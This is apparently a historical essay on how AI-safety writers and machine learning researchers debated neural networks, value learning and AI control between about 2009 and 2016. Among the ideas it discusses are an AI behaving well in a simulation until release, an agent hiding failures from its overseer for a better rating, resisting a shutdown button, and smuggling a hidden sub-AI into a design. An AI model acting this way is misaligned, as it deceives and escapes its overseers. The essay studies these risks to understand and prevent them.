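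Deep learning indirectly supported Cannell's argument. By then, simple learning algorithms on fast hardware led in vision and speech and had mastered some Atari games, and some networks had developed internal features like those in the corresponding parts of the cortex. Cannell wrote that these results proved that general learning with little built-in knowledge was a path to AGI, and perhaps the only one. That overstated the evidence, since DQN, the system that learned the Atari games, still did badly at games that needed long-range planning.

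Cannell still had to explain how a brain made of general-purpose parts could carry out a sequence of steps, such as counting. He thought the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, work somewhat like a computer's central processor by controlling which parts of the cortex exchange information. In his simplified model, 100 modules have 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible routes between them, and a fully connected controller needs 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million connections. With 1,000 modules it would need a trillion, so a large system would have to omit most of these connections. He was unsure whether the basal ganglia work this way.

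### Cannell on the route to AGI

If the brain is a universal learner, engineers can build a general learner and train it instead of designing each mental ability separately. Cannell considered the adult mind 99.999% a product of culture (in the comments he changed "cultural" to "environmental"). He therefore expected the trained learner to think much like a person if it had similar experiences, which meant that whoever controlled the training would largely control the outcome.

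Cannell proposed raising AIs in simulated worlds, starting with worlds that had no computers. Designs that behaved well would move on to more modern worlds and finally to the real one. The developers would keep searchable logs of the AIs' thoughts. The AIs were not supposed to know that they were in a simulation, although Cannell thought that suspicion alone would do little harm if they had no idea how to get out. One commenter asked how anyone could tell from a neural network's logs whether it knew. The plan depends on a good answer, because an AI that knew could behave well until its release.

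Cannell thought AGI could be "surprisingly close". A single graphics card could already run a network of about 10 million neurons and 10 billion connections. A reader calculated that a brain with 150 trillion connections would need 15,000 such cards, and asked why Cannell had earlier suggested 1,000. Cannell answered that computer circuits are so much faster than neurons that an AI could use fewer of them, and that the brain's connections are noisy and partly redundant.

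Cannell also estimated the cost of the research. He guessed that researchers had tried about 40,000 designs on the way from the perceptron to modern image recognition, and that AGI might take a million trials. If each trial lasted ten simulated years and each of those years took one graphics card ten years to compute, the total would be 100 million card-years, or $100 billion at $1,000 per card-year. Every number here is a guess, and the number of trials is especially uncertain. But he treated AGI as an engineering project with a budget, whereas Muehlhauser had written two years earlier that AI probably needed mathematical insights that nobody could schedule.

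Cannell also sided with Hanson against Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion. He expected future AIs' abilities to come mainly from what they had learned and from their computing power, and only slightly from better designs. He returned to his disagreement with Yudkowsky in 2023.

### Objections to the universal learner

The first critic in the comments on *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* pointed out that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, that damage to one of them can leave a person unable to recognise faces, often permanently, and that a newborn horse can walk within hours. Cannell replied that a region may specialise simply because of which nerves reach it, that damage destroys whatever the region has learned, and that innate movements come mostly from the brainstem. These are reasonable answers, but they reduce the dispute to how much of the brain's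 function is learned, since Cannell himself wrote that the brain was not a pure universal learner.

The critic also argued that people must have more built-in knowledge than neural networks, because people learn from far fewer examples. Cannell answered that someone who picks up an Atari game has already learned to see and use their hands. That earlier learning explains part of the difference, but DQN had practised each game for hundreds of times as long as the human tester.

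They also disagreed about parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The critic claimed that no machine learning system had efficiently learned a function like this, which takes many interdependent steps, and doubted that more computing power would help. Another reader then trained a small recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a memory, to learn parity in a few minutes on a laptop. Finding settings that worked took some trial and error, and the reader admitted that the method was hardly better than searching through simple programs. Soon afterwards DeepMind reported a larger success with parity. The critic then said they now thought neural networks were more general than they had believed, which was unusual because people in these threads seldom changed their minds over a new technical result.

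The most serious objection for safety came from a commenter who wrote that any value built into people would have to reach an AI by some means other than universal learning. Cannell's theory allows for such values, since it gives newborns a reward system. He suggested, for example, that genes supply a crude detector for things that are the size of a face, move and make speech-like sounds. In adolescence, the brain connects this system to the much better face recogniser it has learned, and sexual attraction develops.

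An AI with a person's experiences but a different reward system could learn the same facts and want something else. This weakens the claim that control over training is enough, unless training includes the choice of rewards. Cannell agreed that his plan still needed a solution to the value learning problem.

### Would an AI share human concepts?

An AI needs some concept of a right before it can respect people's rights, and nobody has a complete definition to give it. Sotala's *Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI*, a paper for a 2015 workshop on AI and ethics, addressed this problem. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New paper*, he reviewed evidence that the brain generates its concepts with a fairly small set of rules, which engineers might be able to imitate. He also listed obstacles: human thought depends on having a body and was shaped by evolution, people form concepts partly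 through social life, and researchers would need a way to compare a person's concepts with a machine's.

Sotala wrote in the LessWrong announcement, *My new paper: Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*, that he hoped to start a new subfield. One reader was confused because Sotala had asked in the draft abstract for a way to specify concepts while also calling them impossible to define. Another explained that you can teach someone what the moon is by describing it or by pointing at it, and training on examples works like pointing.

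Kaj Sotala turned to deep learning in four posts, later collecting them on the Alignment Forum as *Concept Safety* (2019). The opening post (Sotala 2015) started from a worry that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had raised in 2012. Suppose people want to order an AI to stay inside a lead box but can't rigorously define "this lead box". They could teach it with feedback, but an AI without human genes might generalise from the feedback differently from a human child. Sotala suggested that there might be a best way to organise the data for a given task, in which case very different learners could arrive at similar concepts.

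He supported this with word vectors. A network that learns to tell valid sentences from invalid ones gives each word a long list of numbers, and words with related meanings end up with related lists. A simplified example with two numbers per word shows how this works:

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| man | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| woman | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| king | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| queen | 0.88 | 0.92 |

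Going from "man" to "woman" adds 0 to the first number and 0.8 to the second. Adding the same amounts to "king" gives (0.90, 0.90). "Queen" is √(0.02² + 0.02²), or about 0.03, from that point, while "woman" is 0.7 away and "king" is 0.8 away, so "queen" is the nearest word.

The network learns to represent gender without being programmed to, because this helps it accept "the king sat on his throne" and reject the same sentence with "her", as its training requires. Real word vectors have many more numbers, and gender is usually spread over a lot of them. The arithmetic is approximate, and researchers usually exclude the words in the question from the possible answers, which makes the results look tidier.

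Other networks place photographs in the same space as words. Training puts pictures of dogs near the word "dog". The trained network then puts a picture of a cat roughly near "cat", even if its training included no pictures of cats. A Stanford group had done this with eight known categories, and a Google group used 1,000 and built on AlexNet, the image classifier of Krizhevsky and colleagues. Sotala cited AlexNet only in a quotation from Christopher Olah, who wrote explanations of neural networks, but he used it as evidence about AI safety, which very few writers on AI risk had done.

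Sotala raised an objection to his own argument. The word vectors reflect human concepts because they were learned from sentences people wrote, and an AI that learned on its own might form different concepts. He answered that feedback from human operators would also reflect how people see the world, and that an AI could learn this view from the feedback. His answer is plausible for concepts that the feedback covers well.

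Cannell commented on the post that Sotala's hypothesis almost followed from theory, since a given task, dataset and amount of computing power has only one best solution, apart from equivalent versions. Sotala replied that the best solution for living cells might not be the best for a digital computer, and that the brain was probably far from the best at recent skills such as abstract mathematics. They had good evidence of similarity for the early stages of vision, where the cortex and artificial networks both learn to detect edges, but edges are much simpler than a concept such as rights.

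Sotala wanted to test the similarity directly. He described an experiment in which Svetlana Shinkareva and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at words for tools and dwellings, and at drawings of them. The researchers trained a program on the brain activity that the words produced in all but one participant, then tested whether it could tell from the remaining participant's brain activity whether that person was looking at a drawing of a tool or a dwelling. It did so reliably for 8 of the 12 participants. Sotala proposed a similar comparison between people's brain activity and an AI's internal activity, and suggested that developers could train the AI to keep the two alike.

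Cannell suggested training a language network to translate an AI's internal states into sentences, so that people could read its thoughts. Sotala objected that the AI's concepts would keep changing. The translator would then need new training examples, and nobody would know for sure what the new concepts meant.

### Where shared concepts could fail

The LessWrong user orthonormal thought *Concept Safety* missed the hard part of the problem. An AI might agree with people about every kind of suffering they know and still misjudge something that only becomes possible with nanotechnology or a new way to manipulate minds. If it looks for the best available action, it may well choose one it has misjudged.

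Suppose an AI rates a million plans and agrees with people about all but one of them. The best of the plans they agree on scores 90. The remaining plan is terrible, but the AI gives it 100. If the AI picked plans at random, it would choose the terrible one once in a million times, but it picks the plan with the highest score, so it always chooses the terrible one. A measure of how well its concepts match human ones on average would barely reflect the problem.

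Sotala compared this to a concept that people define along N dimensions until the AI discovers another. In a later post he proposed that the AI should judge new situations in light of its old values, much as people would have to. He had low confidence in the proposal and thought it might require a very human-like design, including a humanoid body. He added that if present human values don't determine what to do about some new technology, many answers would be equally good. This is fair when people's values leave the question open, but not when people would object strongly if they understood what was happening.

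Another reader pointed out that an AI could understand what people mean and not care. Sotala agreed and said he was describing only part of a strategy. The AI's goals would have to use the shared concepts, and developers would have to make it care about those goals before releasing it.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

In the comments on *Concept Safety*, Cannell suggested using inverse reinforcement learning to give an AI its goals. The AI would search for the utility function that best explains a large record of human behaviour, and then pursue it with more skill than people have. Christiano replied with what he called the "very easy goal inference problem", which is to work out which outcomes are good, given unlimited time and exact knowledge of what a person would do in every possible situation. He had seen no meaningful progress on this.

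Cannell thought that about 100 lines of mathematics might be enough. Christiano doubted this because people make mistakes, and a program given only their behaviour has to separate their mistakes from their goals.

Chess can illustrate the difficulty. A beginner makes ten moves. Seven are the best available, and the other three fall into a trap that always catches this player. One theory is that the beginner wants to win but makes random errors, playing the best move 70% of the time and each of 30 others 1% of the time. That theory gives the ten moves a probability of 0.7^7 × 0.01^3, or about 1 in 12 million. Another theory is that the beginner's goal is to make exactly these moves, which gives them a probability of 1. A program that selects the theory that best fits the moves will choose the second. A stronger chess program that then adopts that goal will fall into the trap too.

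A strong preference for simple theories could rule out the second theory. But Cannell had assumed nearly unlimited data and argued that such a preference would then hardly matter. Christiano answered that this was his point. He said the program would predict people extremely well, but the part labelled "utility function" need not contain what they valued.

After writing out the equations, Cannell saw that a program could put everything it knew about a person into its model of the world and leave the reward the same for every outcome. He suggested training the world model separately, with a limit on its size based on the human cortex, before looking for the reward. He also proposed an experiment in which an AI like DQN would watch expert players and infer the score. Christiano agreed that this would probably beat simple imitation, but did not expect existing methods to learn perfect play except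 in extremely simple environments. By the end, the full approach seemed to Cannell to require reverse engineering the brain, a much larger project than writing 100 lines of mathematics.

Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, later asked what would happen if an AI was overconfident about its values even once, and compared this to pictures that fool image classifiers. Some of these pictures look like noise or wavy lines to people, but neural networks confidently label them as familiar objects. Cannell replied that such pictures exploit networks that always respond the same way, and that random noise inside the network would solve the problem. Researchers have since fooled randomised networks too.

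### Approval-directed agents

Christiano had already described an approach that doesn't require anyone to infer a person's goals. On his blog in late 2014 he proposed "approval-directed" agents, which choose each action as follows:

1. The agent considers the actions it could take next.
2. For each action, it predicts how highly a particular person, the overseer, would rate it after thinking about it at length.
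3. It takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

The overseer could rate a small sample of actions, and a learning program could use those ratings to predict the rest.

An approval-directed agent handles MIRI's off-switch problem differently from a goal-directed agent. It chooses actions by predicting how the overseer would rate them, rather than by comparing how well they serve a goal. If it predicts a rating of 0 for disabling the switch and 8 for continuing its work, it leaves the switch alone. This requires no special rule, but the agent must predict the ratings correctly.

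Christiano also thought that design mistakes would be easier to correct in an approval-directed agent. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to stop people from changing it, but an approval-directed agent has no such goal to protect and would normally let the overseer change it, because the overseer would approve of that.

The main drawback is that the agent can't take a good action that the overseer wouldn't recognise as good. In chess it would play the move that the overseer considers best, even if it could find a better one. Christiano suggested that the overseer could judge small steps in the agent's reasoning instead of its final choice. The overseer could also have more time, powerful computers and assistants, including earlier approval-directed agents. Each generation of agents would then help people supervise a more capable one. Errors might build up over the generations,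 as in Yudkowsky's argument about an AI that rewrites itself, although people could check each generation.

An agent could also get a high rating by misleading the overseer. If the agent expects a rating of 9 for a report that hides a failure and 5 for one that admits it, it will hide the failure. An overseer who thought at length would lower the 9 only with enough information to discover the failure.

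The proposal needs a good predictor of human judgements, but it does not assume neural networks, since any method could supply one. In the discussion of *Concept Safety*, Christiano wrote that he had mostly worked on controlling AI that has abilities like predicting how a person would answer if asked whether things seem to be going well. Training a network on labelled examples is an obvious way to produce such a predictor.

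In his related "steering problem", Christiano asked whether people could use programs with human-level abilities to build something as useful as a well-motivated person with the same abilities. He assumed from the start that people couldn't see how the programs worked inside. He was looking for ways to control AI that people could build with existing techniques, while MIRI began with the theory of ideal agents.

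### Timing, safety and attention

Of the three, only Cannell based his argument on AGI arriving soon. Sotala's proposal did not depend on a date. Christiano expected AI control to become economically important eventually and to get attention if it needed it, but he wanted to understand the problem before then. Even a 75% chance that others would solve goal inference in time would not have changed his outlook much.

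They also disagreed about how learning affects safety. Cannell thought that it would tend to make AIs similar to people. Sotala hoped that it would give AIs concepts similar to people's, but left the question of motivation open. In *New essay summarizing some of my latest thoughts on AI safety* (October 2015), he wrote that he was less worried about AI than before, though still somewhat worried, and that he considered some of the thought experiments about its dangers flawed. Christiano considered prediction useful for controlling AI, but did not think that better prediction alone would reveal what people value.

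Wei Dai's position was between theirs and MIRI's. He thought starting with theory was probably safest, because tests can't cover situations far outside an AI's training. But machine learning was advancing so fast that the theory might come too late, so he wanted people to examine other approaches too.

These ideas got modest attention at the time. *Concept Safety* has 51 points and 45 comments on LessWrong, more points than the main thread on the sale of DeepMind but about a third as many comments. Cannell began his reply by wishing for more posts about what deep learning meant for AI safety, so there were probably few. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on AI safety, recommended a $20,000 grant for Sotala's *Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning*, a project with a particular focus on deep learning. Cannell's post led to a long technical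 debate, and he moved the post to the forum's main section after a reader asked why it wasn't there.

Some of the ideas became more prominent later. In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Bruna and colleagues argued, much as Sotala had, that people and AI systems need to align their concepts before they can align their values. In 2017 Christiano and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg, trained neural networks on people's judgements about which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. AI companies later used versions of this method to train chatbots.

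## What machine learning researchers told the risk writers

Cannell, Sotala and Christiano argued mostly with other readers of blogs and forums. A few machine learning researchers also answered the risk writers' questions or met them in person, and some of those exchanges survive in writing.

### Kruel's questions and Legg's forecasts

Between 2011 and 2013 Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, asked researchers by email what they thought about the dangers of AI. LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists interviews with 36 people. Several specialized in logic and other symbolic methods, and a few, such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers, did not work on AI at all. Jürgen Schmidhuber was the best-known neural network researcher on the list, which does not include Hinton, LeCun or Bengio.

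Kruel asked experts when AI would be as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, how quickly it might then improve itself, and how likely it was to cause human extinction. He didn't ask about methods, so they could answer every question without giving an opinion on neural networks.

Shane Legg's answers are still informative because he had recently co-founded DeepMind and had already explained on his blog how he thought AGI would come about. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back. He thought researchers lacked the right algorithms, and he looked to the brain for hints. He believed neuroscientists already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward, and that it used a form of temporal difference learning, the technique behind TD-Gammon. He considered the cortex harder and did not expect neuroscientists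 to help much with it for at least five years.

Legg guessed that within ten years engineers would develop something to fill the role of the cortex, using deep belief networks and several other methods. A deep belief network is a neural network with many layers that learns one layer at a time, at first without labels. Legg had read that graphics cards could train large ones about 100 times faster than ordinary processors. He had described a similar future in a London talk that October, which Wood (2009) reported in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*.

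Legg's forecast came closer than any of MIRI's to describing DQN, which joined a deep network to reward learning four years later. He got a detail wrong, since neither DQN nor AlexNet learned one layer at a time. He also had an unusual advantage as a forecaster because his own company built DQN.

His dates changed little, but his confidence is harder to pin down.

| Date | Legg's forecast for human-level AI |
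|---|---|
| December 2009 | Most likely year 2025, mean 2028, 90% chance of a date between 2018 and 2036 |
| 2011, interview with Kruel | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050, if no catastrophe halts progress |
| 31 December 2011 | "Unchanged": log-normal, most likely year 2025, mean 2028 |

In 2009 Legg left only a 10% chance for all dates outside an 18-year window, but in his interview with Kruel he gave 10% to dates after 2050 alone. The log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, is again narrower. Counting from the start of 2012, its mode of 13 years and mean of 16 imply a 90% chance of human-level AI by about 2036, fourteen years earlier than he had told Kruel.

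Carl Shulman, who worked on AI risk with the Singularity Institute, challenged the 2009 figures in the comments. He asked how Legg could be 90% sure when people with similar knowledge, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right," and added that cognitive science usually struck him as speculative. He said the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI shared roughly his estimates, but admitted that this was quite likely selection bias.

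Legg was much less certain about the danger itself. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said nobody had a good estimate. He still ranked AI as the number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He expected the developers of a human-level AI to make it superhuman themselves, after which it might improve itself very fast or not at all.

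Kruel also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before building it. Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem. Nobody agreed on how a human-level AI would work, so although some theory might help, he thought an abstract analysis would be "very shaky". A reader objected that researchers could study a range of possible designs and check that the whole range was safe before building any of them. MIRI later took roughly the same position in its agenda, without specifying any design.

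Kruel's last question was about milestones. Legg said AGI would be getting close once a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw input and output, and carry what it had learned from one game to another. DQN, in the *Nature* paper of February 2015, met half of this milestone, since it learned 49 games but carried nothing over between them. Legg kept to his date for years. TIME recalled the 2011 forecast in a profile of him, and in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* he gave the same odds for an AI that can do the mental tasks most people typically do.

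### A meeting about MIRI's strategy

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three critics of MIRI's plans. Only Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, was working on machine learning at the time. Holden Karnofsky was co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, which was developing the Open Philanthropy Project, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript in January, with a list of disagreements that all five had approved.

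In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Muehlhauser says the fastest route to AGI is probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". In May he had left machine learning out of his list of developments that could speed up AI. He did not want MIRI to follow this route because he thought a safe system, like an autopilot, needed a different design from the start.

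Amodei doubted that every part needed such care. He pointed out that nobody could say exactly what went on inside the best perceptual systems, but he thought this didn't necessarily make an AI containing one dangerous. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine that Google had built a vision system as good as the human cortex, using statistical learning much like a neural network, and to say whether putting it into a Friendly AI would be unsafe.

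Yudkowsky said he was "basically happy" with it, provided that people understood the learning algorithm reasonably well, even if the learned parameters were a separate mass of data, and that the module supplied beliefs rather than decisions. He was far more nervous about a population of evolving programs, or about anything that chose how the AI would modify itself. His position was milder than in his 2008 chapter, where the opacity of neural networks had seemed to rule them out. The line between beliefs and decisions is hard to draw for DQN, which DeepMind described less than two months later. Its network only estimates future points, which is a belief, but the program then takes the action with the highest estimate.

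### Goals

In the meeting, Amodei discussed goals only in relation to an imagined question-answering system, or oracle, that understands English as well as a person does. He made no general claim about whether neural networks would have goals. Yudkowsky thought any sufficiently powerful system would contain something that compares possible paths and picks the one leading to a certain result. Amodei asked him, "It seems like you're saying that systems very strongly want to have goals. Why?"

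Amodei granted that an oracle might search and choose in a goal-like way internally, but suggested that at the top level it might not conceive of itself as doing much more than printing an answer on a screen. Yudkowsky replied that low-level goals without high-level goals made no sense to him. He thought people could build an oracle with no goals at all, but that it would take about 50 more years of work than a Friendly AI. He expected humans and AIs to build AGI together, and an AI can't help design itself without design goals.

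The answer surprised Amodei. He had thought MIRI considered a goal-free oracle impossible or unsafe, but Yudkowsky mainly objected that it would come too late. That objection depends on AI doing much of the design work. If people could reach AGI by training ever larger networks themselves, the argument for internal goals would need another basis. Steinhardt too doubted that AI would do so much of the design work, and said that AIs below human level would not have a huge impact on the development of later ones.

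They also argued about Yudkowsky's old example of an AI that makes smiley faces instead of making people happy. Steinhardt called such an AI "extraordinarily dysfunctional", and Amodei thought it odd that a machine could model people well enough to cause smiles but have such a brittle goal. He suspected that many dangerous AIs would fail at something else first, so that safety and competence would go together to some extent. Yudkowsky answered that the AI in the example fully understood the difference between smiles and happiness, and that its programmers had misunderstood its goal.

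Yudkowsky said that an AI's false beliefs show up because "reality bites back", but its wrong values do not, a point that also came up in the DeepMind thread three months later. By this stage Steinhardt largely agreed, and added that an AI would form concepts of the things people care about, but those concepts would have no connection to its actions. This answers Amodei's argument only for AIs that get far enough to be dangerous, and doesn't settle how many would break down earlier.

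### Tests and transparency

Steinhardt wanted statistical guarantees of good behaviour and doubted that logical methods would scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky trusted such guarantees only when the new case resembled the tested ones. If 1,000 items drawn at random from a barrel all work, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 1,002 chance that the next is faulty. But the rule can't be applied in the same way to one real-world attempt after 10,000 successes in simulation, because the conditions are different. Yudkowsky wanted to prove things about how an AI reasons and modifies itself, while leaving its beliefs about the outside world probabilistic.

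Steinhardt replied that the world changes all the time, so an AI that couldn't cope with change would never become powerful. This argument is reassuring only if systems that fail in new conditions also do badly in familiar ones. The car recogniser that Torralba and Efros tested is a counterexample, because it did much worse on an unfamiliar collection of pictures than on the one it was trained on.

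The discussion then turned to whether people could understand an AI's plans. Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI to design a protein factory to cure malaria. The design also contains the seed of a second AI, labelled "malaria curing efficiency modulator", and the explanation is too long for anyone to follow. Amodei suggested having the AI predict the future with and without that component. People would notice that the two predictions differed. Yudkowsky replied that somebody might have stopped the AI from looking more than a year ahead because they thought this was safer.

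Yudkowsky conceded that if Friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason. Amodei called this the "linchpin" of their disagreement. Yudkowsky thought researchers first looked for whatever worked, then tried to understand it if that was easy. Steinhardt thought getting a program to work and understanding it went together, because people have to debug their programs.

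Yudkowsky recalled an earlier ideology that favoured neural networks nobody understood. When Steinhardt remarked that neural networks were still around, Yudkowsky said, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt answered, "No, neural networks are the hottest thing around."

Yudkowsky then distinguished the old networks from deep belief networks, whose users examined the middle units to see what categories had formed. Steinhardt called these a rebranding of neural networks, but agreed that researchers now liked theoretical justifications and transparent internals. In context, Yudkowsky may have meant that the ideology had lost. But a year after AlexNet, he described the field as it had been a few years earlier. AlexNet was not a deep belief network, and its builders had no theory of why it worked so well.

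### What MIRI should work on

MIRI's best-known technical problem in 2013 was the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty with self-trust that its agenda later covered. Steinhardt had assumed MIRI considered it a real barrier to AI. Yudkowsky said he had chosen it because it was precise enough for others to start working on, and that it might never arise in the AI people eventually build. Readers of the agenda could easily have made the same mistake as Steinhardt.

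Steinhardt was much more excited about a question he had heard from Christiano, which was how an AI with unlimited computing power could acquire a utility function it doesn't know at the start. Yudkowsky proposed another problem, how to build an AI that leaves its shutdown button alone. Steinhardt's first solution was a program that reads an input every thousand steps and halts if the input is 1. Yudkowsky objected that an AI stacking red blocks would put its hand between the person and the button, since it can't stack blocks once it is off. Steinhardt accepted this, but thought the harder version depended on solving other problems first.

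Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for a small team that Yudkowsky had trained. He thought it needed a field the size of string theory, and that MIRI should spend more time with people who worked on AI. Amodei thought a clear description in English would be enough to get academics started, but Yudkowsky expected that he would have to solve at least half of each problem before anyone else would take it on. In a follow-up that MIRI (2014) summarised, Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that he would begin with badly engineered systems and people's growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser had once drafted an article that took this approach, but some people weren't excited about it.

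### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute's open letter partly tested that disagreement. It called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and its signatories included Bostrom, Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Hassabis, Legg and Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators. After Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants, the institute received about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million. Karnofsky and Amodei had been right that academics would come forward, at least when funding was available.

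GiveWell's August 2015 review, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, which Open Philanthropy used to decide whether to enter the field, quotes the letter and its attached research priorities document. The letter credits successes in speech recognition and image classification to shared theory, data and processing power. The passage doesn't name neural networks, although they were behind the recent gains in both tasks.

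The priorities document discusses the intelligence explosion cautiously, reporting that an earlier panel of AI researchers had been sceptical of the idea but still wanted better ways to understand and verify complex systems. It also suggests that researchers could extend or criticise MIRI's work. The institute's call for proposals distinguished verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). Both questions apply to neural networks. For example, an image classifier meant to detect tanks may do exactly what its training rewarded and still have learned to recognise the weather in the photographs instead.

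GiveWell was unsure how many signatories were worried about losing control of AI. It reasoned that if they were worried, the danger should be taken more seriously, and that if they had signed without thinking about it, well-placed people were neglecting the question, which was also a reason for concern. No motive for signing could therefore have counted against the danger, so the signatures are better evidence that the subject had become respectable than that the risk was real.

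### Advice to a funder

Steinhardt and Amodei had meanwhile become scientific advisers to Open Philanthropy, and Amodei had moved to Baidu's AI laboratory in Silicon Valley to work on speech recognition. In March and April 2015 they and Chris Olah, who studied what happens inside neural networks, gave Karnofsky an introduction to machine learning. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* records it.

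It is a far better account of deep learning than anything in MIRI's papers or *Superintelligence*. It credits the AlexNet paper with sparking much of the excitement, and attributes the recent progress to larger networks, more data and more computing power. It also describes DeepMind's Atari system, but it does not forecast AGI.

The three advisers said that most research aimed at accuracy and neglected other goals, including fairness, transparency and calibration. A calibrated program is right about 90% of the time when it assigns 90% confidence to its answers. If two image classifiers each label 1,000 pictures and get 700 right, but one assigns 70% confidence to every label and the other 99%, they are equally accurate, but only the first gives users a fair idea of how often to expect a mistake. Calibration is harder to work on than accuracy because nobody can judge it from a single prediction.

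Olah was developing ways to visualize what each layer of a network does to its data, first in networks small enough to draw and then in large ones at Google, such as a translation system. Amodei described having little theory to guide his own work, where choosing the number of layers or the order of the training examples was "more of an art than a science". Olah and Amodei listed transparent and robust AI among the areas where the next five years might bring interesting progress, and work on reducing AI's risks among those that industry might neglect.

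Steinhardt wrote a 2015 essay on the long-term and short-term challenges of AI safety, which GiveWell quotes at length. He argued that AI could be unusually hard to control because it may pursue goals in unexpected ways, may learn too fast for trial and error, and will work in open-ended settings. Engineers can check a bridge against a few known properties such as tensile strength, but nobody has such a list for an AI. Even for a speech transcriber that works almost perfectly, it is unclear how to define "working" formally.

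Steinhardt also wrote that machine learning made it easy for an AI to acquire knowledge but hard for it to acquire values, because the world might never "tell" an AI that its values were wrong. This is Yudkowsky's 2013 argument in machine learning terms, but Steinhardt drew a different practical conclusion. He recommended research on value learning, verification, transparency and weakly supervised learning, in which the training data only indirectly indicate the right answer. The quoted passages are about machine learning in general, not neural networks specifically.

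GiveWell's own list of promising research, based on advice from Amodei and Steinhardt, has five items: learning values, calibration, decisions that people can understand, robustness to changes in context, and better user interfaces. The item on robustness is close to Yudkowsky's worry about tests in the wrong barrel. In the review, which does not name deep learning, GiveWell also adopted his answer to the complaint about smiling faces, that the danger was an AI that pursues a flawed goal, not one that misunderstands people. But it kept Karnofsky's doubt that advanced AI would be an agent from the start. Amodei contributed a concern that MIRI and Bostrom's institute had largely left aside: advanced AI could upset the military balance between countries, including nuclear deterrence.

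### What the risk writers took up by the end of 2015

MIRI's writing about opacity shows the researchers' influence most clearly. In October 2013 Yudkowsky thought that neural networks had lost out and that researchers had come to prefer transparent methods. By the summer of 2015 Soares was using deep neural networks as his main example of powerful systems that nobody understood. Steinhardt's correction may have contributed to this change, but by then the success of neural networks was also obvious.

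MIRI's agenda included value learning, which Steinhardt had preferred to the Löbian obstacle, and a separate paper covered it. Steinhardt deserves only part of the credit, since Dewey and Bostrom had already worked on the idea. The agenda also included the shutdown problem, but Yudkowsky had suggested that. Christiano's work on approval-directed agents went furthest towards the researchers' way of working.

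MIRI did not adopt the rest of the programme. The six topics in its agenda did not include calibration, statistical testing or the inspection of trained networks. By then Muehlhauser had left MIRI to become a research analyst at GiveWell, where Amodei and Steinhardt were advising on the same subject.

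## The later dispute over whether these writers misjudged neural networks

In March 2016, while DeepMind's AlphaGo was playing Lee Sedol, the LessWrong user cousin_it wrote that Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against neural networks, and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach. People have argued about this ever since, mostly in forum comments, and they often misunderstand each other because "bet" can mean a forecast that neural networks would not get far or a decision to spend MIRI's time and money on something else.

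### The AlphaGo thread

Wei Dai replied by asking what other approaches MIRI should consider. He had opposed MIRI doing AI research at all, because it had few resources and would have to limit itself to designs it could predictably make Friendly, while its competitors could aim for ability alone. But the only other safety approach he knew of that anyone had developed much was Christiano's, and he was sceptical of that too.

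Christiano's latest proposal, ALBA, built on his idea of approval-directed agents. A person trains a weak AI, which helps train a stronger one, and so on. Christiano meant it to work with almost any AI technology, including neural networks. Wei Dai doubted that more than a tiny share of people could supervise such a system. In his example, a trading partner sends your AI an offer to merge the two sides' AIs under a new design. Your AI can't judge some of the arguments in the offer, you can't safely read them because a superintelligent AI wrote them, and your bargaining position gets worse with every second you wait.

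Christiano answered that people could supply the necessary judgements beforehand as training data, if the AI was good enough to learn from them. If it wasn't, he thought any other approach would have trouble avoiding the same time pressure. He expected specialists to do the supervising and everyone else to trust them, as people already trust the makers of software they can't inspect. He admitted he had not thought about bargaining in this way before.

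One participant suggested that MIRI study what modern networks did well and badly, predict where they would improve next, and work out which parts of the safety problem would become easier or harder as a result. Another, probably Wei Dai, asked what MIRI would do with the answers, since neural network researchers were busy racing to the next milestone and had little reason to listen to an organization that had built its reputation among mathematicians and decision theorists. The same person described MIRI as betting that its unusual approach would prove much easier or better than the mainstream one, an outcome that looked "increasingly unlikely but still not impossible".

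Wei Dai was right that few alternatives existed, but that was partly because few people had looked for any. By May, MIRI had announced that half its team would work on systems inspired by neural networks, so its researchers evidently thought useful work was possible.

Someone else in the thread asked why anyone needed Friendly AI if people could stop AI from acting without human approval. Opaque systems would then be less dangerous, because people could check each recommendation without understanding how the system reached it. A defender of MIRI's concerns replied that competition would push people out of the process. Trading programs already acted within fractions of a second, and some missile defence systems gave their operators only seconds to accept or override a plan. The critic answered that armies and businesses want control as well as speed. Companies have since let AI agents write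 and run code with little supervision, which suggests the defender was closer to the truth.

### Did Yudkowsky bet against neural networks?

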